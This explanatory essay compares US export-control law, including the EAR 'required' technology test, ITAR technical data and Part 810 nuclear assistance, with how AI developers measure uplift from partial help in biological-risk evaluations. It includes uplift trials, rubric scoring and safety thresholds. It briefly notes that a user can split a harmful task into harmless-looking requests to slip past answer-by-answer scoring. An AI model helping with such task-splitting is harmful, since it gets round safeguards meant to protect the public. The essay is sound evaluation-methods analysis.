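# Export Control Precedents and the Evaluation of Partial Technical Help from AI Models

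## What export controls and AI capability evaluations each decide

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, information or services to a foreign place or person. Governments use export controls to oversee trade in weapons and in civilian items that can help someone make them. A dangerous-capability evaluation, a much newer practice, tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can help cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers and some government institutes run these tests, often before a model is released.

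An export is often only a single part, a drawing, a machine with many harmless uses, or an hour of an engineer's advice. Likewise, an AI model may explain one step of a dangerous project, correct a mistake in another, and leave the rest to the user. In both cases, someone has to judge whether help that is harmless or incomplete by itself should count. Export control agencies have made that judgment for decades under written tests. Evaluators of AI models have to make a similar judgment whenever a model gives partial help, meaning output that advances some steps of a task without completing it.

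### How an export control regime works

An export control regime is built around a list of controlled items. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and the arms trade, the list usually names military items and dual-use items (civilian ones that also have a use in weapons), and an item needs a licence if it meets stated technical specifications.

The specification is often a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the main American regulations for civilian items, defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion arithmetic operations per second) in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A machine's use does not affect its classification, so a weather-forecasting computer just above these figures is a supercomputer under the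 regulations, and a computer just below both is not, even if a weapons designer would find it useful.

Export controls also cover things related to each listed item. The American list for civilian items, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems and space vehicles. Each category has the same five groups: finished equipment and its components, the equipment for testing and producing it, materials, software, and "technology", which here means information. A machine and the know-how behind it therefore have separate entries, and the entry for the know-how depends on the entry for the machine. Information is controlled only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance, which is a narrower test than usefulness.

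People can also pass on know-how without any document, as when an engineer stands beside a foreign technician and corrects one mistake after another. The American rules for military items cover this kind of help directly, as a "defense service". *§ 120.32 Defense service*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines the term to include assistance to foreign persons, including training, in designing, making, repairing or using a military item, whether the help is given in the United States or abroad.

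Even a listed item may not need a licence. Exporters of civilian items check the reason for control in the list entry against the destination on a table called the Country Chart to see whether the entry creates a licence requirement. The recipient also matters. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that an export review requires knowing the "who", "what", "where" and "why" of the transfer, and staff screen the people and institutions involved against lists of restricted parties. Catch-all controls address part of the "why" by covering unlisted items because of their intended use or user.

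### The American rules and the international lists

The United States divides export control among several agencies. Civilian items with possible military uses, purely commercial goods and some munitions come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are the responsibility of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and assistance with them. The ITAR are stricter. According to Berkeley Lab, exporting an item on the Munitions List requires a State Department licence, with very few exceptions.

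The Energy Department's rules on nuclear assistance, 10 CFR Part 810, are less well known but bear more directly on partial help because they deal only with technology and assistance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material. The Energy Department's *Part 810 Conference* page lists "the transfer of knowledge and expertise" among the transfers the rules may cover.

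Part 810 has two kinds of permission. A general authorization approves a whole class of activity in advance. The Department of Energy (2026) brought the number of approved destinations to 51 when it added Thailand. American companies may send certain nuclear technology and assistance to these places without asking first, but they still have to report what they send. Activity outside the general authorizations needs specific authorization, which the Secretary of Energy grants case by case. Assistance with the most sensitive technologies, such as enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, always needs specific authorization, even for a close ally.

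Similar advice can require different authorization depending on the recipient's situation. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* describes a company that wants to share good operating practices outside the approved destinations. If the recipient runs an existing reactor in a country with an international safeguards agreement, and the advice concerns operational safety, the company can use a fast-track general authorization, which requires it to notify the department 45 days ahead and wait for written approval. If the recipient is still building its reactors, the company instead needs a specific authorization, unless it shares only public information.

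American lists draw on international ones. SIPRI counts four informal groups of supplier states whose lists serve as the main reference for their members' controls and for those of many other countries:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, deals with nuclear equipment, materials and technology.
- The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, deals with exports that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.
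- The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987 and covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related dual-use items.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use items.

All four groups work by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. Russia, which belongs to every group except the Australia Group, has been blocking them. In response, some governments have adopted their own controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing after discussing them in Wassenaar. Even without a veto, negotiating an addition can take a long time. That pace suits AI testing poorly, because developers replace the models being tested every few months.

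### Technology, technical data and exports

Four terms do most of the work when the thing in question is information.

*Technology*, in the EAR, is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including spoken remarks, drawings, computer files and whatever a person can learn by looking at the item. A technician's explanation, over the telephone, of how to realign a milling machine is technology, but whether the call requires a licence depends on the machine, on whether the explanation meets the "required" test, and on who is listening.

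*Technical data* is the ITAR's term for controlled information about military items. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* includes information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defense article, such as non-public assembly instructions for a fighter aircraft's landing gear. It also includes classified information and software directly related to defense articles. The definition excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. It therefore excludes a lecture on metal fatigue but may well cover an unpublished fatigue analysis of that landing gear.

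The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines an *export* as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing an unpublished repair manual to a customer in Brazil is an export, just as shipping the machine would be.

A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and it counts as an export to that person's home country. The release can happen through conversation or through an inspection that reveals the technology. For example, if a laboratory in California gives a French researcher on a temporary visa a non-public briefing on how to build a controlled instrument, the law treats the briefing as an export of technology to France.

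The American systems differ on which country counts as "home", so the same briefing to the same listener can be an export to different countries depending on which agency's rules cover the subject. For example, an engineer might grow up in India, become a Canadian citizen and then give up Indian citizenship. Under the EAR, a release to this engineer is an export to Canada, the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the ITAR it is an export to every country where the engineer has ever held citizenship, so India counts too. The Energy Department has considered nearly this case under Part 810, and would generally look only at Canada.

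### Evaluations, uplift and baselines

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers choose a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, and measure how far the model can carry it out or help a person do so. They might give the model exam questions or have it work alone on a practice computer network. They might also recruit people and compare how they perform with and without the model. They then use scoring rubrics and controlled trials to turn the results into findings.

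Where the worry is about help to a person, the quantity of interest is *uplift*: the increase in the person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with a stated baseline. The *baseline* is the set of tools and information that the evaluator assumes the person has without the model. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the baseline tools and the model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone),

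where P stands for probability.

An invented example shows why the baseline matters. If 25 in 100 people complete a task with the model, a search engine and textbooks, and 10 in 100 complete it with only the search engine and textbooks, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group could also use last year's model and 22 in 100 finished, the uplift would be 3 points. If the comparison group worked from memory and only 2 in 100 finished, the difference would be 23 points, but it would combine the help from the model with the help from the search engine and textbooks. The new model's answers are the same in all of these cases. An uplift figure is close to meaningless without both its baseline and a description of the participants, since a specialist may gain little from an explanation that greatly improves a beginner's chances.

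The value of partial help depends on what else the recipient has, so it can't be judged from the help alone. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3 percent. A model that makes one step certain doubles this to about 6 percent, but the person is still almost sure to fail. If one of the remaining steps is entirely beyond the person, the same help adds nothing, because the chance of finishing stays at zero. The example is simplified, since people working on real projects can retry, find collaborators or take another route.

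### A decision about a transfer, an estimate of an effect

A licensing officer decides yes or no, sometimes with conditions, on whether a stated transfer may go ahead, and does not have to produce a number of this kind. When a licence is required, the decision must come before the transfer. Exporters commonly make the first assessment of whether a control applies, which is also a yes-or-no question. If they are unsure under Part 810, they can ask the Energy Department, which normally replies within 30 days.

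An evaluator estimates the size of an effect, with a margin of error. The estimate usually concerns a type of user, such as a beginner with some laboratory training, whom the evaluator has to imagine or recruit. The evaluator is not judging an actual transfer to an actual suspect.

The many numbers in export control lists measure items. The petaflops in the supercomputer definition, for example, describe a machine. Neither that definition nor the definition of technology includes a measure of how much an explanation helps the person who receives it. There is also no baseline in the evaluator's sense. The closest equivalent is the rule that published information falls outside the EAR, which exempts what anyone could have read anyway. That rule depends on the information and not on the recipient, so it applies whether or not the recipient would have found the information on their own.

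The seriousness of a transfer matters when regulators set a penalty. Under Part 810, the Energy Department sets civil penalties by weighing the gravity of the violation and the violator's culpability, among other factors, up to a legal maximum that was $112,131 in 2022. Regulators don't need to weigh these factors to find a violation. Under the EAR, someone who releases controlled technology without a required licence has broken the rules whether or not the recipient ever builds anything with it.

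An AI developer that has measured a model's uplift still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, so it needs a view on how much uplift is too much. It also decides with less information than a licensing officer, who can approve one buyer and refuse the next. A developer that releases a model to the general public makes one decision for all its users, mostly without knowing who they are.

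## How AI evaluations score partial help

AI developers usually release a model with a system card, a technical report that includes the results of the model's safety tests. Each test needs a rule for scoring partly correct answers, and these rules differ a lot. An explanation that gets nine things right and one wrong can score 90 percent under one rule and zero under another.

Developers also differ in how much they publish about their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that each included useful details the others left out.

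### Questions with an answer key

A set of questions with known answers is the cheapest test to run. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life science research, has separate sections for troubleshooting, knowledge relevant to biological risk, open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, and a virology test whose questions can have more than one right answer.

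Outside evaluators use similar sets. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory virology. The expert baseline is 21.6 percent.

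The marking rule has a large effect on scores like these. On several of the biology tests, each question lists a set of statements, and the test-taker must identify exactly which ones are correct to get credit. If a question has ten statements and a test-taker judges each one independently with 80 percent accuracy, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, it is about 35 percent. The improvement more than triples the expected score, whereas a rule that gave credit for each statement would raise it only from 80 to 90 percent.

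In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) marked the same answers both ways. They had novices answer biology questions with and without access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They marked each answer right or wrong, and also counted how many selections the participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Novices with models did better on both measures, so right-or-wrong marking did not create the difference, though it may well have made it look bigger.

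A score on a question set also measures how the model performs alone, and people using the model sometimes do worse or better than that. On a molecular biology test in the same study, the models alone scored 0.492 out of 1, while novices who could consult models scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, novices with models scored 0.278, higher than the best model alone at 0.211.

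SecureBio's 61 percent score excludes questions the model refused to answer and comes from a version with some safeguards switched off. It estimates what the model knows. SecureBio states that its scores do not represent the help available under normal safeguards, and a member of the public using the released product might get much less help.

Finally, a person can split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, so scoring single answers may miss the total.

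### Credit for steps, and errors that sink a plan

Evaluators often score longer pieces of work, such as a written plan, with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. The score is the fraction of the available points that the work earns.

The meaning of a 0.7 score depends on which points are missing. For example, a plan for launching a weather balloon might get nine of ten marked items right, including the permit, parachute and radio, but specify a gas that is heavier than air. The plan would score 0.9 even though the balloon couldn't rise. Adding up points gives each item the same value regardless of the others, but in a chain of steps, one failure can cancel the value of the rest.

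Some evaluators therefore count critical failures, meaning errors that would make the whole plan fail. Under the strictest rule, even one critical failure means the plan fails. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reports both critical failures and rubric scores from a virology trial. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mean rubric scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

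One can describe the fall from 6.6 to 4.3 in very different ways. It is a third fewer fatal errors. It is also no change at all for an average plan under the strict rule, since four fatal errors fail a plan as surely as seven. Or suppose that errors fall at random across plans, so that the number in each follows a Poisson distribution. The share of plans with no critical failure is then e^(−6.6), about 0.14 percent, for the older model and e^(−4.3), about 1.4 percent, for the newer one. That is a tenfold increase in the chance of a sound plan, and also an increase of little more than one percentage point. (Real errors probably cluster, with careful participants making few and careless ones many, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

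The strict rule has its own weakness because it treats a plan as final, even though people notice some of their mistakes as they carry a plan out. Someone who fills a balloon with the wrong gas finds out within a minute and can try another cylinder, while an error that only shows up after weeks of work may end the project. A count of critical failures does not distinguish between these errors unless the graders also record how easy each one is to discover and repair.

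Some partial scores are easier to interpret because what they measure comes in degrees. On a SecureBio test called ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it, and its score is a percentage of the published performance. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological safeguards removed scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent, depending on the task. A tool with 78 percent of the published performance still works, but less well, whereas a procedure that is 78 percent complete may have produced nothing.

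An evaluation can also avoid a misleading total by keeping its scores separate. In OpenAI's exploratory test EUREKA-Bench, a model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), graders score a method's accuracy and novelty separately. This would distinguish a model that makes a small, reliable improvement to a standard method from one that proposes something original but useless, while an average could make them look alike.

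### What experts can judge

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then report how useful that help was. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. Turner quotes their finding that the model "shows weakness" when prompted this way and struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

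Specialists can spot errors that no answer key anticipates, and they can tell a real advance from a fluent restatement of the literature. But the judgment of two experts, with no comparison group, is hard to turn into an estimate of uplift. OpenAI also withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, so outsiders can't check how the experts reached their conclusion. The test used minimal prompts, which represent only one kind of user, so the result has little bearing on what the experts could have achieved by working seriously with the model.

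Anthropic's exercise for its newest model was closer to that second question. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable is open to all users, while organisations doing work such as biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic had teams, some of them experts, use Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

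*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest composite score, but no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. A report can evidently earn the top composite score even when the graders doubt that anyone could carry it out, and the composite alone doesn't show this.

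The graders also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Time saved is an appealing measure of partial help because it gives credit for unfinished work and has a natural unit. It differs from uplift in the sense of a change in the probability of success, because saving three weeks may decide the outcome for a team with a deadline but hardly matter to one with a year.

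The 15-day figure is also open to question because it is the graders' estimate of something nobody tried. Participants made a similar judgment when 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but a large laboratory trial in 2025 found that people are not very good at judging how useful AI is. Over the trial's eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

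### Trials with a comparison group

Trials with a comparison group don't depend on such guesses. In 2025, Anthropic ran early trials of this kind to measure how much Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and report that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3.

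These trials were small. Zhang and colleagues give 8 to 10 participants as the typical size of earlier uplift studies. In a group of eight, a single participant who scores 90 percent instead of 10 raises the average by ten points. The trials also measured written plans, so they could not test whether anyone could have carried out those plans.

Zhang's team, from Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests for AI models), SecureBio and several universities, ran a larger and longer study. They recruited 57 novices in two groups. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of these typically did one long task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants without AI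 used ordinary internet search with AI features turned off. Those with AI could use several models from different developers, because people outside a laboratory can do the same.

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and a little over 17 percent with them, which is between three and four times as high. If uplift is defined as a difference, it is about 12 percentage points. These figures all describe the same answers, but "4.16 times" sounds the most alarming.

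On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study deliberately gave novices ample time. The experts could also search the internet but not use AI, so the result does not mean that novices with models match experts who also use them.

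One test in the study went against the trend. On a long virology task, novices without AI averaged 0.582 and novices with it 0.534, which is statistically no difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this explains the result, because finding the paper was a large part of the work. If so, the test is a neat demonstration of how much depends on the baseline. (The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so it isn't a clean demonstration.)

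### More steps, but no more finished projects

All of this was desk work. To find out whether the help carries over to physical work, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest and longest trial of its kind.

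The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models together with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block risky requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment, so the groups started with similar training. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work, without instruction, through five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

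The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Very few people in either group completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
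| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Measured as a difference in probability, uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points for the whole sequence, a difference of one person, and plus 13.5 points for cell culture alone. The cell culture difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The group with AI also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

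Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with AI was ahead on 21. Using a statistical model of how far participants progressed, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. A grader who gave credit by step would therefore conclude that the models probably helped, while one who looked only at completion of the core sequence would find no benefit.

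The DNA assembly results offer a partial explanation. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it. But the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models made it easier to start but did little to help with a harder obstacle later on. The AI group fell behind only at the final completion of this task.

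The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the steps are not independent. Steps within a task come in sequence, so someone who never starts the task is missing from all of them. If AI mainly helps people to begin, the lead at the first step will carry over to later ones without further help from the model.

How much the step-level progress matters depends on what would have happened after the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, and someone working in secret has no fixed end date. But participants in the trial skipped much of the work. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore doesn't show how often step-level progress would lead to a finished project.

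The trial also cannot rule out a real effect on completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 12 and 27 percent. Actual rates were near 6 percent, which left too few successes to compare. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. They take this as evidence against very large effects, which seems fair for those models and users.

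The pooled estimate is much smaller than the gain that Zhang and colleagues found, even though the two studies used some of the same models. This is probably partly because answering a question is different from doing something by hand. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video of someone handling cells is a strong baseline. The participants also varied in how they used the models, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture. Yet heavier users did no better on cell culture, so asking more questions doesn't appear to have helped.

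These results describe models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. The delay is hard to avoid. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An eight-week laboratory trial does not fit into that schedule, so developers have a strong reason to rely on question sets and shorter exercises when they decide whether to release a model.

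### The thresholds that scores feed into

A developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. It also specifies whom the model would be helping and sometimes what that person already has, and both details matter when evaluating partial help.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 system card, OpenAI describes the High threshold for biology as whether a model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The April 2025 version of the framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It also sets an unusual baseline, comparing the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

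Without the fixed date, evaluators might compare each new model with last year's, and every increase could look small even when the total was large. Suppose a person has a 10 percent chance of completing some task without AI, and each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points. By the fifth model the chance is 25 percent, and a baseline from 2021 captures the whole increase. But nobody can recruit a comparison group from 2021, so evaluators have to approximate one. The internet-only groups in the two 2026 studies are a reasonable attempt, though they had several more years of videos and papers to draw on.

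Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's safety framework, also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers existing weapons, and the policy has described the people it concerns as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and the version in use in early 2026 gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as its example. Anthropic has since changed the CB-2 threshold, as its *Risk Report* (2026) records for August. The test is whether the model would "significantly help" these people, against a baseline less definite than a calendar year.

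The test in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is instead whether a model gives people with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, so a small increase in the chance of an enormous disaster could count for as much as a large increase in the chance of a lesser one. That isn't obviously true of a test based on whether a model meaningfully helps a novice.

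Each threshold is defined around a particular kind of actor, so a test that informs one threshold may not apply to another. The novices in the laboratory trial resemble the people in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. Their results have almost no bearing on CB-2, and the exercise with expert teams is much more relevant to it. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sections for evaluations of High and Critical biological capability. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

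A model can also give a great deal of help and remain below a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. A model can provide such uplift without reaching CB-2 because that threshold specifically concerns novel weapons.

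These thresholds have no equivalent of the petaflops figure for supercomputers. They don't specify how many percentage points of uplift are "meaningful" or "significant", or how many critical failures a plan may have before it stops counting as help. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what higher result would have triggered the threshold. In a passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on one of its newer tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

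Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This made it less urgent to resolve the uncertainty about partial help before release, but the model may not have needed the restrictions.

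## When a piece of information counts as controlled technology

Unlike the wording of the AI developers' thresholds, the central word in the EAR's test for information, "required", comes with an official worked example.

### A line at 400 MHz

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits required technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of an item. It gives the example of an imaginary product X, which is on the control list only if it runs at 400 megahertz (MHz) or more. A manufacturer with production technologies A, B and C can make an X that runs at 399 MHz at most. Adding D and E lets the manufacturer reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are required technology.

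This is not what "required" means in ordinary English. Perhaps nobody can build an X of any speed without A, in which case most people would say that A is required. Under the EAR it isn't, because A also goes into the slower X that the list leaves alone. The test compares two versions of a product and picks out the know-how that only the controlled version needs:

{A, B, C, D, E} − {A, B, C} = {D, E}.

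The comparison with the slower product is essential. If removing any one of the five technologies would leave the manufacturer below 400 MHz, then the manufacturer needs all five, and asking which ones it needs would not distinguish D from A. The slower product is a little like an evaluator's baseline, except that an evaluator's baseline describes the tools a person has.

Under the EAR, the size of a contribution does not affect whether it counts as required technology. A, B and C may take a manufacturer from nothing to 399 MHz, while D and E add a single megahertz, yet only D and E are required. Improvements above the controlled level also seem to count, because the definition covers "exceeding" that level as well as achieving it. A technique that takes X from 450 to 500 MHz would presumably be required technology, while one that takes it from 200 to 399 MHz would not.

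Required technology can also have harmless uses. Suppose D also improves hearing aids. The definition allows for this, since different products may share required technology. The Canadian rules are more explicit. According to an archived guide from Global Affairs Canada, such technology "remains under control even when applicable to any uncontrolled item". So D stays controlled even when it is sent to a hearing-aid company. D is "peculiar" in the sense that it is needed for the fast X but not the slow X, even if it has other uses.

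With a few exceptions, the Canadian guide also exempts from control the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain and repair an item that is uncontrolled or that the government has already approved for export. A company with permission to buy a machine can therefore usually get the instructions for running it.

### What the example leaves open

The example gives results for only two combinations, A to C and A to E. It gives no speed for A, B, C and D without E. If D does nothing until E arrives, an exporter who sends D alone has not enabled anyone to cross the line. I would be surprised if a regulator let D go on that ground, 

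because the definition applies to a "portion" of the technology and the example labels both D and E as required. Still, one could read it to mean that D and E are responsible only as a pair.

Technologies A to D may already be enough to make X run at 400 MHz, with E only raising its frequency further. An exporter has to know which combinations work to apply the test. The example provides that information, but with real know-how, most of the effort may go into finding out which combinations work.

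Substitutes raise another problem. Suppose technology F does the same job as D. If "required" meant indispensable, neither would qualify, since a manufacturer could always use the other, and products that can be made in many ways would have the least controlled know-how. A test of peculiar responsibility seems to fit better, since it would treat both D and F as required technology in whichever process uses them. An evaluator has a similar problem when a model explains one of several workable methods. The uplift depends on whether the user would have found another method anyway, but that does not affect whether D is required.

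The definition does not mention the recipient at all. D is required technology when it goes to a company that already has A, B and C, and also when it goes to a company that has none of them and can do nothing with D. Conversely, a company might have everything except A. Sending it A would turn a certain failure into a success, the largest uplift possible, and yet A is not required technology. (The exporter might need a licence for other reasons, such as the company's purpose.)

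Another definition in the EAR does take the recipient's competence into account. "Build-to-print technology" is production know-how sufficient for an "inherently capable end user" to make or repair an item from engineering drawings. It must not reveal design methods or detailed manufacturing know-how, and the recipient must not need the provider's help. The same drawings might be enough for a good machine shop but useless to a beginner, so the definition has to specify a kind of recipient, much as AI developers specify a novice or an expert team.

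Techniques that only speed up production are harder to classify. A technique that halved the time needed to make a 400 MHz product, without changing its performance, does not seem to be responsible for that performance. But in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams, time saved was one of the main things graders estimated.

### Controls without a number

Many entries on the control list have no figure like 400 MHz. Under a note to the definition, "characteristics" and "functions" can then come from the item's description, with a standard dictionary used for terms the regulations don't define. The note's example is an entry for military aircraft that has no performance level and covers aircraft specially designed for a military use.

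Under this note, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts, "regardless of significance". Suppose one document explains how to shape a bracket that holds equipment found only on military aircraft, and another describes a much better way to build wings, which makers of civilian and military aircraft both use. The bracket instructions would be required technology for the military aircraft and the wing method would not, even though it would help an air force far more.

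The comparison is the same as in the 400 MHz example, with a civilian aircraft in place of the slower X. But a control based on function lacks the crude test of significance that a numerical threshold provides, where know-how counts only if it helps the product reach or exceed the threshold. Even a trivial fragment of know-how can therefore count if it belongs only to the controlled item.

An AI evaluation that used this rule would give credit for details that occur only in dangerous projects and ignore general skills, however useful. The rule may be a reasonable way to decide which topics need attention, but it would be a badly misleading measure of help, since a person may already know the specialized details and lack the general skills.

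The rules that apply to information also depend on the item it belongs to. BIS gives the example of a component on the Commerce Department's list that a manufacturer will install in an aircraft on the State Department's Munitions List. Unclassified know-how required to make the component stays under the Commerce Department's rules unless the Munitions List specifically names it. This approach ties the know-how to the component, whereas an evaluator who scores help by its place in the whole project would consider its contribution to the aircraft.

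### Six activities and one conjunction

Whether information about running and looking after a machine counts as controlled technology depends on the word "use", which the EAR defined in 2004 as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". The definition does not make clear whether the information released must cover all six activities or only one.

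The question matters most for deemed exports, because a foreign student in an American laboratory may learn to operate a controlled machine without learning to overhaul it. Some senior licensing officials at BIS thought the "and" in the definition required all six activities, so teaching the student only to operate the machine would not need a licence.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General disagreed in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), arguing that the definition could simply be a list of examples of use. The office accepted that BIS normally approved all six activities when a machine went abroad, because the buyer would need them, but it argued that one person in a laboratory was unlikely to have the know-how or the responsibility for all six.

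The inspectors looked for the origin of the wording, but BIS could not provide any documents about it. Among the international groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had the same definition as the United States, while the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime used either "or" or a list with no connecting word. The Defense Department's export control office read the American definition as "and/or". At a meeting near the end of the review, senior BIS officials agreed that the definition should read that way.

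At least two of the nine universities the inspectors visited had fermenters well above the size at which controls begin, and students, researchers and employees could usually get access to them. The inspectors concluded that if a release had to cover all six activities, the aim of controlling technology for such equipment became "almost unobtainable".

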